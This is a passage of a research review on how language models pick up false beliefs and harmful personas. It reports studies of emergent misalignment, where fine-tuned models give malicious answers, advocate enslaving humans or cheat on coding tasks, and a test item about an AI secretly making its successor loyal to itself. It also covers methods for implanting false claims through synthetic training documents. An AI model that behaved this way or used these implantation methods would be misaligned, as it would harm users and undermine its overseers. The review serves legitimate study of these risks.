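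Compression motivated these experiments, but Krestnikov says he did not measure whether it was the mechanism behind the results. The work is a single-author preprint on formal mathematics. Its largest models are tiny compared with commercial ones, and he makes no claims about commercial models.

### What is true and what sounds true

Consistency could also help a model recognise truth, whether or not it makes true answers more probable. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) studied a very small model trained on texts in which true statements appeared with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts, then more slowly learned to separate true from false internally, because this improved its predictions of later text. But the same ability helps a model continue a false document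 with more falsehoods, so it is no reason to expect true answers in general.

A model might also learn a simpler distinction, between claims that sound true and claims that don't. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested for this in two families of open models, Olmo 3 and Apertus, whose developers publish checkpoints, or copies of the weights saved during training. They first showed the model claims with obvious true or false labels, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. These examples fit two rules equally well, "say whether it is true" and "say whether it sounds true".

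The two rules gave different answers on the test claims, which were 287 surprising truths, such as that silver conducts electricity better than copper, and 277 common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to "True" and "False", so a badly formatted answer couldn't affect the score.

Models switched suddenly back and forth between following truth and following plausibility instead of improving steadily, even after trillions of tokens of training. The same thing happened on other tests in which an easy pattern competed with the right answer. In one, the answers to the example sums ran 1, 2, 3, and the model had to work out the next sum instead of continuing the count. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model got 81 percent right after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion.

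Ordinary noise doesn't seem to explain the reversals, since scores on standard benchmarks stayed stable and one more training step barely changed the answers. On the counting test, averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them. Ignorance is also a poor explanation for many of the errors. If a model had never learned about silver, it would get the claim wrong throughout. A model whose score drops and soon recovers probably had much of the knowledge all along.

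Across the suite, larger models followed the right answer more often, while smaller ones switched to it more slowly or never did. Larger models still had reversals, but on harder tasks, and they did no better than smaller models that had used the same amount of computation. Wen and colleagues think that general methods and shallow shortcuts compete for a limited number of weights, and that the most recent training text may determine which prevails. On the counting test, they could push a model toward either one by choosing its next training text. An advantage for truth therefore seems to be something a model can temporarily lose rather than a fixed property of training.

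The choice of checkpoint also affected the results of later training. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned different checkpoints on insecure program code, which earlier research had found can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Some checkpoints became more likely to choose harmful answers, and others became slightly safer. The researchers also compared an Olmo checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens, which had done well on their tests, with one from 4.9 trillion, which had done badly. After identical training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions and the later one 29.8 percent. After general assistant training, the earlier checkpoint was also more robust to attacks in which someone writes the first words of the model's reply, scoring 53 percent against 21. These results mainly compare two checkpoints from one model, so they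 are weak evidence about how well the tests predict later behavior in general.

### Consistent bodies of false belief

None of these studies tested a real conspiracy theory or pseudoscience, so applying their results to such beliefs is an inference. Astrology is a good candidate for a falsehood that training would not penalise, because it is consistent. A birth date determines a sign, the sign determines a list of traits, and thousands of pages apply roughly the same table. A model can store the table in little space and use it to predict what an astrologer will write. Many popular misconceptions, including those in TruthfulQA, are consistent on a smaller scale. For example, people who think that a broken mirror brings bad luck nearly all say that it lasts seven years. Planted documents written to agree with one another would also be consistent.

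Conspiracy theories are a more mixed case. People who think President Kennedy was killed in a plot blame the CIA, the Mafia or Cuban exiles. Their disagreement should weaken the claim against each suspect, but all of their texts repeat the claim that there was a plot. A model trained on these texts might learn the general suspicion more readily than any one version of events.

False beliefs in the real world also have to fit with facts from other subjects, which most of Krestnikov's false rules did not. A flat earth has to fit with time zones, lunar eclipses and flight routes, which appear in countless documents unrelated to the debate. Each conflict requires an extra excuse, so the belief takes more space to store. In a side experiment, Krestnikov added cross-checks from other areas of mathematics to problems with a consistent false rule. The correct answer then won 60.5 percent of pairs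 at 86 million parameters, compared with 51.4 percent without the checks. He used only the pairwise measure here, so the result is tentative. If it holds, models most easily learn false beliefs that are orderly and rarely conflict with a checkable fact, a description that fits astrology's vague accounts of character better than a flat earth.

Even a belief that takes little capacity to store may not appear in a model's answers. When a user asks whether Mars affects people's tempers, a model that has learned both astrology and astronomy could draw on either, and the compression argument doesn't predict which one it will use.

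## The view that models learn kinds of speaker

A third explanation is that models learn kinds of writer, or personas. People's beliefs are correlated. Someone who thinks NASA faked the Moon landings, for example, may also distrust vaccines, and may write about both in the same tone. A model can predict such a person's text more easily if it learns the kind of writer and infers what that writer would say on other subjects. On this view, a model learns astrology as something astrologers say and astronomy as something astronomers say, so its answer about Mars depends on which kind of writer the prompt suggests.

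### Inferring the speaker

In its simplest form, the idea is a weighted average:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(persona | prompt) × P(answer | persona, question)

The first factor is the probability of each persona given the prompt, and the second is the probability that this persona gives the answer. In the earlier example of 800 mostly wrong forum posts and 200 mostly right reference pages, the false answer had an overall probability of 0.7. If the prompt opens with a formal phrase that appears in half of the reference pages but only 5 percent of the forum posts, the probability that the text is a reference page rises from 20 to 71 percent, and the probability of the false answer falls to 0.44. With greedy decoding, the model now answers correctly, although the phrase has nothing to do with the question.

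This also follows from counting frequencies separately for each setting. The persona view makes a further prediction when the corpus contains no text by a certain kind of speaker on a certain question. A model that had learned only frequencies would have no basis for predicting the speaker's answer, but one that had learned personas could infer that a writer who is careful about medicine and law will probably be careful about geology too. The best evidence for personas is therefore behavior that carries over from one subject to another.

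On this view, post-training would mostly change which persona the model adopts. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as learning to simulate many characters, and post-training as bringing out and refining one of them, the Assistant. That would explain why an assistant rarely states the falsehoods it has learned.

### Truthful and untruthful speakers

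In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to true and false answers. They proposed that a model groups reliable sources by features they share, such as a formal style, and then answers as the group suggested by the prompt would. This can only work if reliable sources resemble one another in the corpus.

The researchers first tested whether a model's internal activity shows which group it will imitate. They gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an early open assistant, and trained linear probes on its activity as it processed each question to predict whether its answer would be true. The best probe scored about 65 percent on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. A probe applied before the question appeared did no better than guessing. The probes beat chance in five of the six largest question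 categories, so the topic alone doesn't explain the result. But the probes may have detected something simpler than a persona, such as a false assumption in the question.

Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. The share of true answers rose from 39 to 74 percent. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10 percent, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia didn't improve it. Part of the gain may come from the surface clues in TruthfulQA's answers. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score from 54 to only 59 percent, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31 percent. The evidence that untruthfulness carries over is therefore stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

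The most direct test used an artificial corpus of equations, each labelled with the name of its writer. Each of the four operators had a true and a false meaning. For example, the true meaning might be addition and the false one subtraction, so that combining 3 and 2 would truly give 5 and falsely give 1. Writers A, B and C used all four operators. Writers D to G used only three, so the corpus never showed what they would write with the fourth. In one version, A and B were nearly always right and C was nearly always wrong. In the other, each of the three was right about two operators and wrong about the other two, with little overlap.

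In the first version, a small model trained on the corpus tended to give the true result of the fourth operator when writing as G, who had been right about the other three. It tended to give the false result when writing as D, who had been wrong about them. The second version showed no clear pattern, and the model tended to give false results even when writing as G.

Overall frequency can't explain why the model favored the false result for D, the fourth operator, in the first version, because on average about 63 percent of the equations with D were true. The model must have used something like a type of writer. This is much harder to do with real text, where not every sentence is labeled with its author and reliable authors don't agree about everything.

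Joshi and colleagues also used probes to read both the true and the false result from the model's internal activity, whichever writer it was imitating. The probes were right 79 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 24 to 48 percent for the result of an unrelated operation. The model apparently computed both results and then selected one. If large models do the same, training an assistant to be truthful may change which answer it selects without stopping it from computing the false one.

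### Harmful attitudes and emergent misalignment

Contempt for a group is harder to explain by counting claims, because it isn't a single claim that corrections could outnumber. On the persona view, it is one trait of a speaker, which a model learns together with the speaker's false claims and manner. If so, training that makes one of the speaker's traits more likely should make the others more likely too, even if the training text never mentions them.

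A 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues seems to fit this view. They fine-tuned assistants on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and advocated enslaving humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means roughly that a model acts against the people it is meant to serve. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model.

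Training on secure code did not have this effect. In another control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the broad misalignment then largely disappeared, even though the text was almost the same. The persona view predicts this difference, because someone who quietly gives a stranger unsafe code is a different kind of person from a teacher who shows students what unsafe code looks like. Counting statements about humans can't explain the misalignment, because the training examples were about programming.

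Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) replicated the effect with other training topics in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times and had another language model grade the answers. Between 17 and 35 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4 percent after training on good advice. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that the effect also depends on the checkpoint.

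### Whether fine-tuning brings out a persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They produced the same effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, personal finance and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. They got similar results by using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. Because a reward is a number and contains no harmful text to copy, they suggest that the training drew on something already in the model.

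The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many components, called features, some of which people can interpret. One feature was active in every misaligned model they examined, and they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the misaligned models. Some reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in the notes they wrote before answering. Fine-tuning on only 200 good examples removed the misalignment caused by the insecure-code training. Such a quick reversal is easier to explain if that training had changed which existing persona the model used than if it had created a new one.

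To find the kind of text that such features come from, Vetter and colleagues ranked one million web documents by how strongly each activated a feature that could cause misalignment. Fan pages about fictional villains, first-person accounts of abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces ranked near the top. Many of these pages would not normally count as harmful. The models' actual training data is secret, so the ranking can't show that the models learned the features from these documents.

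Fine-tuning on the documents did not reliably make models misaligned. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.6 percent, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini also turned the documents into new questions and answers. Training on these raised the rate to 10.4 percent in Gemma 3, one of the open models, compared with 4.0 percent for pairs based on random documents. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the villain was already in the model and that the question-and-answer pairs attached it to the assistant's role. But they can't tell whether the effect came from the format or from a model having written the text.

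Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close a model's internal activity on each test prompt was to its average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts that had been farther away produced answers that were less evil, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets. This pattern did not appear when they simply instructed a model to be evil. Changing the format of the training examples but not their content, for instance by rewriting medical advice as code, cut misalignment by about half on average.

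These results count against the idea that fine-tuning switches a model completely to an evil character. They are compatible with the weighted average, in which a villain can become more likely on prompts that resemble the training examples and stay unlikely elsewhere. But a persona this local predicts little more than ordinary generalisation from similar examples would. Distance from the training examples helps predict where a change will appear, but it largely fails to explain why the same insecure code is harmless in the security-course control, where a student asks for it.

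Researchers also disagree about whether different kinds of bad training bring out the same persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that harmful training in four unrelated domains relies on a shared structure, which is present in the model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking this structure during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, and adding it to a model with no harmful fine-tuning caused misalignment. Li and colleagues studied one model and found almost no similarity between the internal changes caused by training on insecure code and those caused by training on bad medical advice. When they removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice, that model became more misaligned.

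The persona may not be very coherent either. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. Of the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned. The persona view could explain the latter as villains who lie about themselves, but it would then have to allow for so many kinds of villain that it would be difficult to test.

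### Training on text about AI

An assistant presents itself as an AI, so the persona view suggests that its behavior may depend on how the corpus portrays AIs. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they used a list of terms to remove text about AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. They replaced the removed text, about 9 percent of the pretraining text, with other text. For two others, they kept the ordinary corpus and added machine-written documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, amounting to about 1 percent of the training text. The AIs behaved well in one set of documents and badly in the other.

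Each of the test's 4,174 questions offered two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the designing AI's own. The added documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but Tice and colleagues wrote none for the other 1,503. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

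| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Frequency can explain much of the first column. Each matching question had about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar choice, so the model could answer it by repeating what the AIs in them usually did. The other questions are a better test of whether the model had learned a general character. On these, the documents about good AIs had a large effect, but those about bad AIs had none. The large effect may only mean that the model learned to pick the more responsible-sounding of two options in a question about AI safety.

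The model trained on documents about good AIs kept its advantage after post-training. When the prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, it chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on the ordinary corpus. But the model trained on documents about bad AIs also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, which does not fit well with the idea that a model turns into the AI it has read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in post-training. A summary of *Alignment Pretraining* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, adds that further fine-tuning on harmless data moved the models back towards their earlier rates.

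These models were small and made simple choices, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run per condition. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test on a more capable model, similar in size to its reasoning model o4-mini. The team trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about good AIs and another on 230,000 about bad AIs, and gave a third copy neither set. All three copies then got the same reasoning training and no safety training.

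On the original questions, the three copies ranked as Tice and colleagues would predict, though the differences were smaller. In most tests of ordinary chat, the copies trained on documents about good AIs and about bad AIs scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third copy. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as whether it cheated on impossible coding tasks, average scores didn't differ significantly. If reading about bad AIs can improve a model's behavior, familiarity with the topic may matter more than whether the AIs in the documents behave well. But the experiment used only about 340 million tokens of these documents and added them after pretraining, so it doesn't rule out an effect from using more documents or adding them earlier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks post-training influences a model's overall alignment much more than pretraining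 does.

### Questionnaires and assigned identities

If a model can speak as many different people, its answers to a questionnaire may reveal little about which ideas it has taken up. Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025), in *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, gave four open models 126 statements from questionnaires that psychologists use to measure a general tendency to believe in conspiracies. One of the four was a copy of another with its safeguards removed. The models rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral.

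Without an assigned identity, the models averaged 3.8 on statements that the truth is hidden from the public, 3.4 on statements that nothing is a coincidence, and 2.2 on statements about UFOs. High scores on some of these statements are weak evidence of a conspiracy mindset. For example, many sensible people believe that politicians usually don't reveal their true motives. The models averaged 3.9 on that statement, and people in an earlier survey averaged 4.05. The models' score is more worrying on the statement that events which seem unconnected often result from secret activities. They averaged 3.8 and people averaged 2.88, though the comparison is rough.

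Corso and colleagues then described people of different ages, sexes, races, incomes and political leanings, and asked the models to predict how each would respond. The predictions were closer to neutral than the models' original answers, so agreement rose wherever a model had disagreed. Predicted agreement was higher for Republicans than for Democrats and for older people than for younger ones, whereas studies of real people have found either more conspiracy belief among the young or no effect of age. These answers show that the models have taken up assumptions about who believes in conspiracies, but a model can predict that a retired Republican distrusts scientists without distrusting them itself.

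When the researchers gave the models a list of conspiracy beliefs to hold, average agreement rose above 4.5, while answers to unrelated control questions hardly changed. Each list covered one theme, such as secret groups, but the researchers also tested agreement with the other themes. The models could evidently infer what else such a person would believe. Frequency within a setting might explain this equally well, because texts that express one conspiracy belief often express others. Corso and colleagues regard adopting an assigned belief as normal instruction-following, but they are concerned by how easily the models did it and how rarely the models refused, compared with more openly harmful requests.

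Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) raise the same problem for political bias in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, an audit in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They asked four models to rate six world leaders from 1 to 5. DeepSeek, the Chinese model, rated Xi Jinping higher than the Western models did, and higher still in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. But it consistently rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi, and Mistral, the French model, didn't rate Macron higher than the others did.

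These ratings come closer to measuring uptake, because nobody told the models whom to rate highly. The effect of language fits the persona view, since a question in simplified Chinese suggests a different speaker, but it could also arise because Chinese and English texts differ in how often they praise Xi. Company policy may also contribute. In its reasoning before one answer, DeepSeek wrote that it should avoid commenting on China's domestic policies.

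The researchers then tested whether assigning a model a favorable attitude towards a leader makes it more likely to agree with false claims about him. They told DeepSeek or GPT-4o how favorable to be, then had it rate its agreement with claims such as that Vladimir Putin rides bears or knelt before Xi. The more favorable the assigned attitude, the more the models agreed with flattering claims. The attitude had a weaker and less consistent effect on agreement with hostile claims, especially in GPT-4o. The researchers used only one flattering and one hostile claim for each leader, so the wording of a single claim could greatly affect the results.

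Chang and colleagues conclude that favorability ratings can help predict which misinformation a model will accept. In their experiment, a model told to admire a leader answered as an admirer would, but role-play would produce the same result. To find out whether DeepSeek's own higher rating of Xi makes it more likely to accept misinformation about him, an auditor would have to measure both the rating and the model's agreement with the claims without telling it what attitude to take. The auditor would then have to check whether the same leaning appears in a task that doesn't ask for an opinion, such as summarising a news report about Xi.

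## What makes a false claim stick in training

The three views suggest different reasons why a false claim might stick. If models follow frequency, the number of times the claim appears, or its share of the training text, should matter most. If consistency matters, a claim should stick better when the documents agree with one another and with what the model has already learned. If models learn kinds of speaker, it should matter who makes the claim. Researchers can test these explanations by adding a false claim to training text and changing one property of the text at a time.

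### Implanting a claim

The most thorough experiments use synthetic document finetuning, which further trains an existing model on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. A language model then listed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, generated ideas for each type, wrote the documents and revised them once. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, per claim.

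The researchers mixed these documents with 40,000 ordinary web texts and trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open assistant model, on the mixture. Without the web texts, the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. They implanted 24 false claims this way, one at a time. The claims fell into four groups that differed in plausibility.

| Group | Example | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
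| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts the claim |
| Events before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Some reports that contradict it |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Facts that contradict it on closer inspection |
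| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history that contradicts it |

They compared the method with two that need less compute. The first puts the claim in the model's instructions, using the most convincing of 20 prompts. The second, mechanistic editing, directly changes the weights that link a subject to a fact.

The tests of generality covered practical tasks, consequences of the claim and rough estimates. Finetuned and prompted models both used most of the claims in these tests, though they did worse on tasks involving egregious claims. Mechanistic editing usually failed, often changing one consequence of a claim but not the others.

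In robustness tests, finetuned models stuck to the false claim more than prompted models did. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Agreement with the claim fell only slightly in the finetuned models but substantially in the prompted ones. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. The finetuned models mostly kept defending the claim and often tried to persuade the other model of it.

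Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce belief in the false claims either. The researchers implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, which can reason before answering, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. In one answer, it noted that baking cakes at 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F.

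The egregious claims were much more fragile. When models were asked to criticise a text that relied on one, such as the inverse cube law, they often rejected the claim.

The evidence from internal activity follows the same order. Ordinary truth probes classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false, except for the egregious ones. Prompted models also passed this test, so it is not very demanding. In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and looked for a single direction in its internal activity that separated the false claims from the true ones. They found one that worked for most of the false claims, but it failed on all the events after the cutoff and on three of the five events before it, so the probe could not distinguish these claims from real knowledge.

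A probe that catches an implanted claim may be detecting something other than disbelief. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text, and the probe seems to have responded to how normal a statement was. Conversely, a model that repeats an implanted claim may only be pretending to believe it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that researchers can't assume a model believes a claim after this kind of training. Slocum and colleagues partly addressed this by telling an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on simple questions but badly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas the finetuned models usually kept the claim.

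### Prior plausibility

The researchers used their own judgement to sort the claims into the four groups, so they also looked for a measure of plausibility that didn't depend on it. Before any finetuning, they recorded the probability the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. Across the 24 claims, this probability predicted most measures of later belief fairly well, accounting for roughly 60 percent of the variation (r² near 0.6). Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 worked less well.

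A post on the forum LessWrong, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, seems at first to contradict this. Its author finetuned Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on three egregiously false claims, including one that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are. A probe converted the models' internal activity into a credence between 0 and 1 for each claim and for related statements. Among the related statements, credences that started very low rose most, and those that started very high fell most. The author concluded that extreme confidence doesn't make a belief stable.

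But a statement that starts at a credence of 0.05 has far more room to rise than one that starts at 0.9, and a large rise can still leave the model unconvinced. In the 8-billion-parameter model, credence in a set of false baking instructions rose from 0.09 to 0.47, while credence in the claim about mathematics rose from 0.40 to 0.94. A model can therefore move a long way towards an implausible claim and still believe it less than a plausible one, which is compatible with Slocum and colleagues' findings.

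The post also measured whether an implanted claim changes a model's related beliefs. For each claim, the author had a language model generate 20 statements that the claim should make more likely, and checked them by hand. For instance, if a new dwarf planet had been discovered, school science curricula would be more likely to have changed. In the smaller model, average credence in these statements rose for all three claims, by 0.05 to 0.27. In the larger model, it rose only for the claim about mathematics, by 0.16, and hardly changed or fell slightly for the other two. The smaller model's credence in unrelated statements also changed, so some of the rise may reflect a less precise update rather than reasoning about the claim's consequences.

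Finetuning on a single false claim can also make a model worse at telling true statements from false ones in general. In the same post, the gap between the 8-billion-parameter model's average credence for plainly true statements and for plainly false ones shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Finetuning on ordinary dialogues left the gap unchanged, but finetuning on a set of mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so falsehood can't be the only cause. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that Qwen3-8B models finetuned on one false claim became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones, even though their scores on three general benchmarks didn't noticeably change.

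### Dose

Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents from 500 to 40,000. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, models usually asserted the subtle claims and the earlier events when asked, while belief in the egregious claims kept rising with more documents.

For the more plausible claims, training on a few thousand documents many times worked about as well as training on 40,000 once, with the total amount of training held constant. But for one egregious claim, reducing the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered belief from 80 to 50 percent.

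None of these synthetic documents contradicted the claim, whereas on the real web a false claim usually competes with the truth. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) paired each of 52 well-established facts, such as that hockey players hit a puck, with a plausible false version, such as that they hit a ball. They wrote both versions as encyclopedia entries, news stories, forum posts and other kinds of text. They then trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on this material alone, with the false version making up 10, 50, 90 or 100 percent of it.

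When 10 percent of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. At 50 percent, they gave it 27 to 33 percent of the time, and at 90 or 100 percent, more than 55 percent of the time. The abstract gives over 55 percent for every share from 50 percent up, but the detailed results support that only for 90 and 100 percent. At every share, about 25 to 35 percent of answers were ambiguous and matched neither version.

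The pattern is clearer without the ambiguous answers. If they were about 30 percent of the total, the false version made up roughly 7 to 13 percent of the remaining answers at the lowest dose and 39 to 47 percent when the text was evenly split. These shares are close to the frequencies in the text, with a slight tilt towards the truth at the even split, which could come from what the models had learned in pretraining.

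A model would prefer the true answer for a long stretch of training, then switch to the false one over a short stretch. When all the training text was false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 steps. Churina and colleagues compare this to the illusory truth effect in psychology, in which people rate a statement as truer after hearing it repeatedly, but they stress that this is only an analogy.

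Their results on individual facts are harder to reconcile with the plausibility effect. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised or dated ones, although a model should have the most evidence for the common ones. The measure was again the size of the shift, so a model's preference for the truth could fall a long way if it began very strong. Late in training, models asked to justify a false answer often produced loops or fragments, so some of the shift may also reflect general damage from the training.

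### Consistency and variety

Slocum and colleagues tested which features of the documents mattered by starting with a deliberately poor set. These documents contradicted the description of the false world in places, mentioned the claim only vaguely, and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as "[Name Here]" in place of a name. The researchers then had a language model fix one kind of fault at a time. Making the documents consistent with the description substantially increased the trained model's belief in the claim, as did stating the claim more directly. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

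It is hard to separate the effect of consistency from the effect of the amount of supporting text here. A document that contradicts the claim in one paragraph supports it less often than one that doesn't, so removing contradictions also increases the share of text in favor of the claim. The result still matters for anyone who relies on clumsy writing to make a model ignore a document, because a model can learn a claim from text that looks fake to a human reader.

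The researchers also tested variety by keeping the total at 40,000 documents and changing how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on consequences and estimates. A slogan copied thousands of times might therefore teach a model to repeat a claim without teaching it to use the claim elsewhere.

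### The credibility of the source

Slocum and colleagues found that changing the people and institutions named in their finished documents made no real difference to how well a claim stuck. If models give more weight to reliable speakers, a claim should stick better when a famous university makes it. In one version of the documents, every person and institution was real and well known. In another, all of them were invented but believable, and a third had no names or affiliations. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

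Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that a source's credibility can matter. They gave famous people made-up aliases and trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on two kinds of text. Definitions stated who an alias referred to, for example that "xyz" was Cleopatra. Questions and answers gave facts about the person under the alias, for example that xyz was a queen. Each definition began with one of two random character strings, each representing a different source. Definitions from the first source always agreed with the answers, and definitions from the second never did.

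The researchers then trained the model on new definitions from both sources, without any questions and answers. All of the new definitions were correct, so only the string at the start of each one indicated whether its source was reliable. The model answered questions better about people whom the reliable source had defined, even though it had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well.

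The effect was small but held up across 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. It disappeared when a source was right only half the time. On the most direct test, which asked for the name behind an alias, definitions from a new source did better than those from the reliable one. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable source, and the researchers couldn't explain it. Perhaps the model had mainly learned to discount the unreliable source, but when they combined the two stages of training, the reliable source did better than the new one.

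These findings are compatible because the experiments differed in at least three ways. Krasheninnikov and colleagues taught the model how reliable each source was within the experiment, using a marker that predicted reliability perfectly. Slocum and colleagues relied on what the model had already learned about famous institutions, which are a much weaker guide to whether a particular sentence is true. Their model also read 40,000 documents that all supported the claim, so better sources may have added little. And the people they named were only one feature of long documents that sounded informed in every version. Neither experiment tested the case that matters most for real corpora, where careful and careless sources disagree.

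In their main experiment, Sutradhar and Roger taught a model to act on claims marked with a tag. They trained it on documents about thousands of false claims. Each document came after a tag containing its claim, and always agreed with that claim. When the researchers put a new false claim in the tag, the model acted on it, without mentioning the tag, in 86 percent of simple tests, compared with 9 percent for the original model. But the trained model gave up such claims more easily under pressure than a model finetuned on documents about the claim itself.

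A claim's source also matters when a model reads conflicting documents in its prompt, though this is a different process from training. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models and found that they preferred information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's information could reverse this preference.

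### From answers to decisions

Most of these experiments judge uptake by a model's answers. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, asked whether a false answer leads to a false decision. They trained eight models on short statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 false statements for each targeted country. For comparison, they trained the same models on true statements in the same positions.

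They then had the models play a guessing game, in which a simple program tries to pick a given country's capital from eight capitals on a board. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. Each capital has its own pattern of correct answers, and the program picks the capital whose pattern is closest to the model's answers. Any two patterns differ on four questions, so a single wrong answer can't change the result. The table gives results for five of the eight models.

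| Model | False capital preferred in direct test | False capital chosen in game, after true / false training | Correct capital chosen in game, after true / false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% / 21.3% | 56.5% / 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% / 5.6% | 88.7% / 85.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% / 2.8% | 95.8% / 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% / 13.4% | 88.1% / 61.7% |
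| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% / 6.4% | 84.2% / 78.9% |

All eight models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 percent of direct tests, but training on the false claim made them choose it in the game only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. Accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, more than the extra false choices explain. If some replies fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the replies as a whole may match Madrid best, so a false claim can cause an error that seems unrelated to it.

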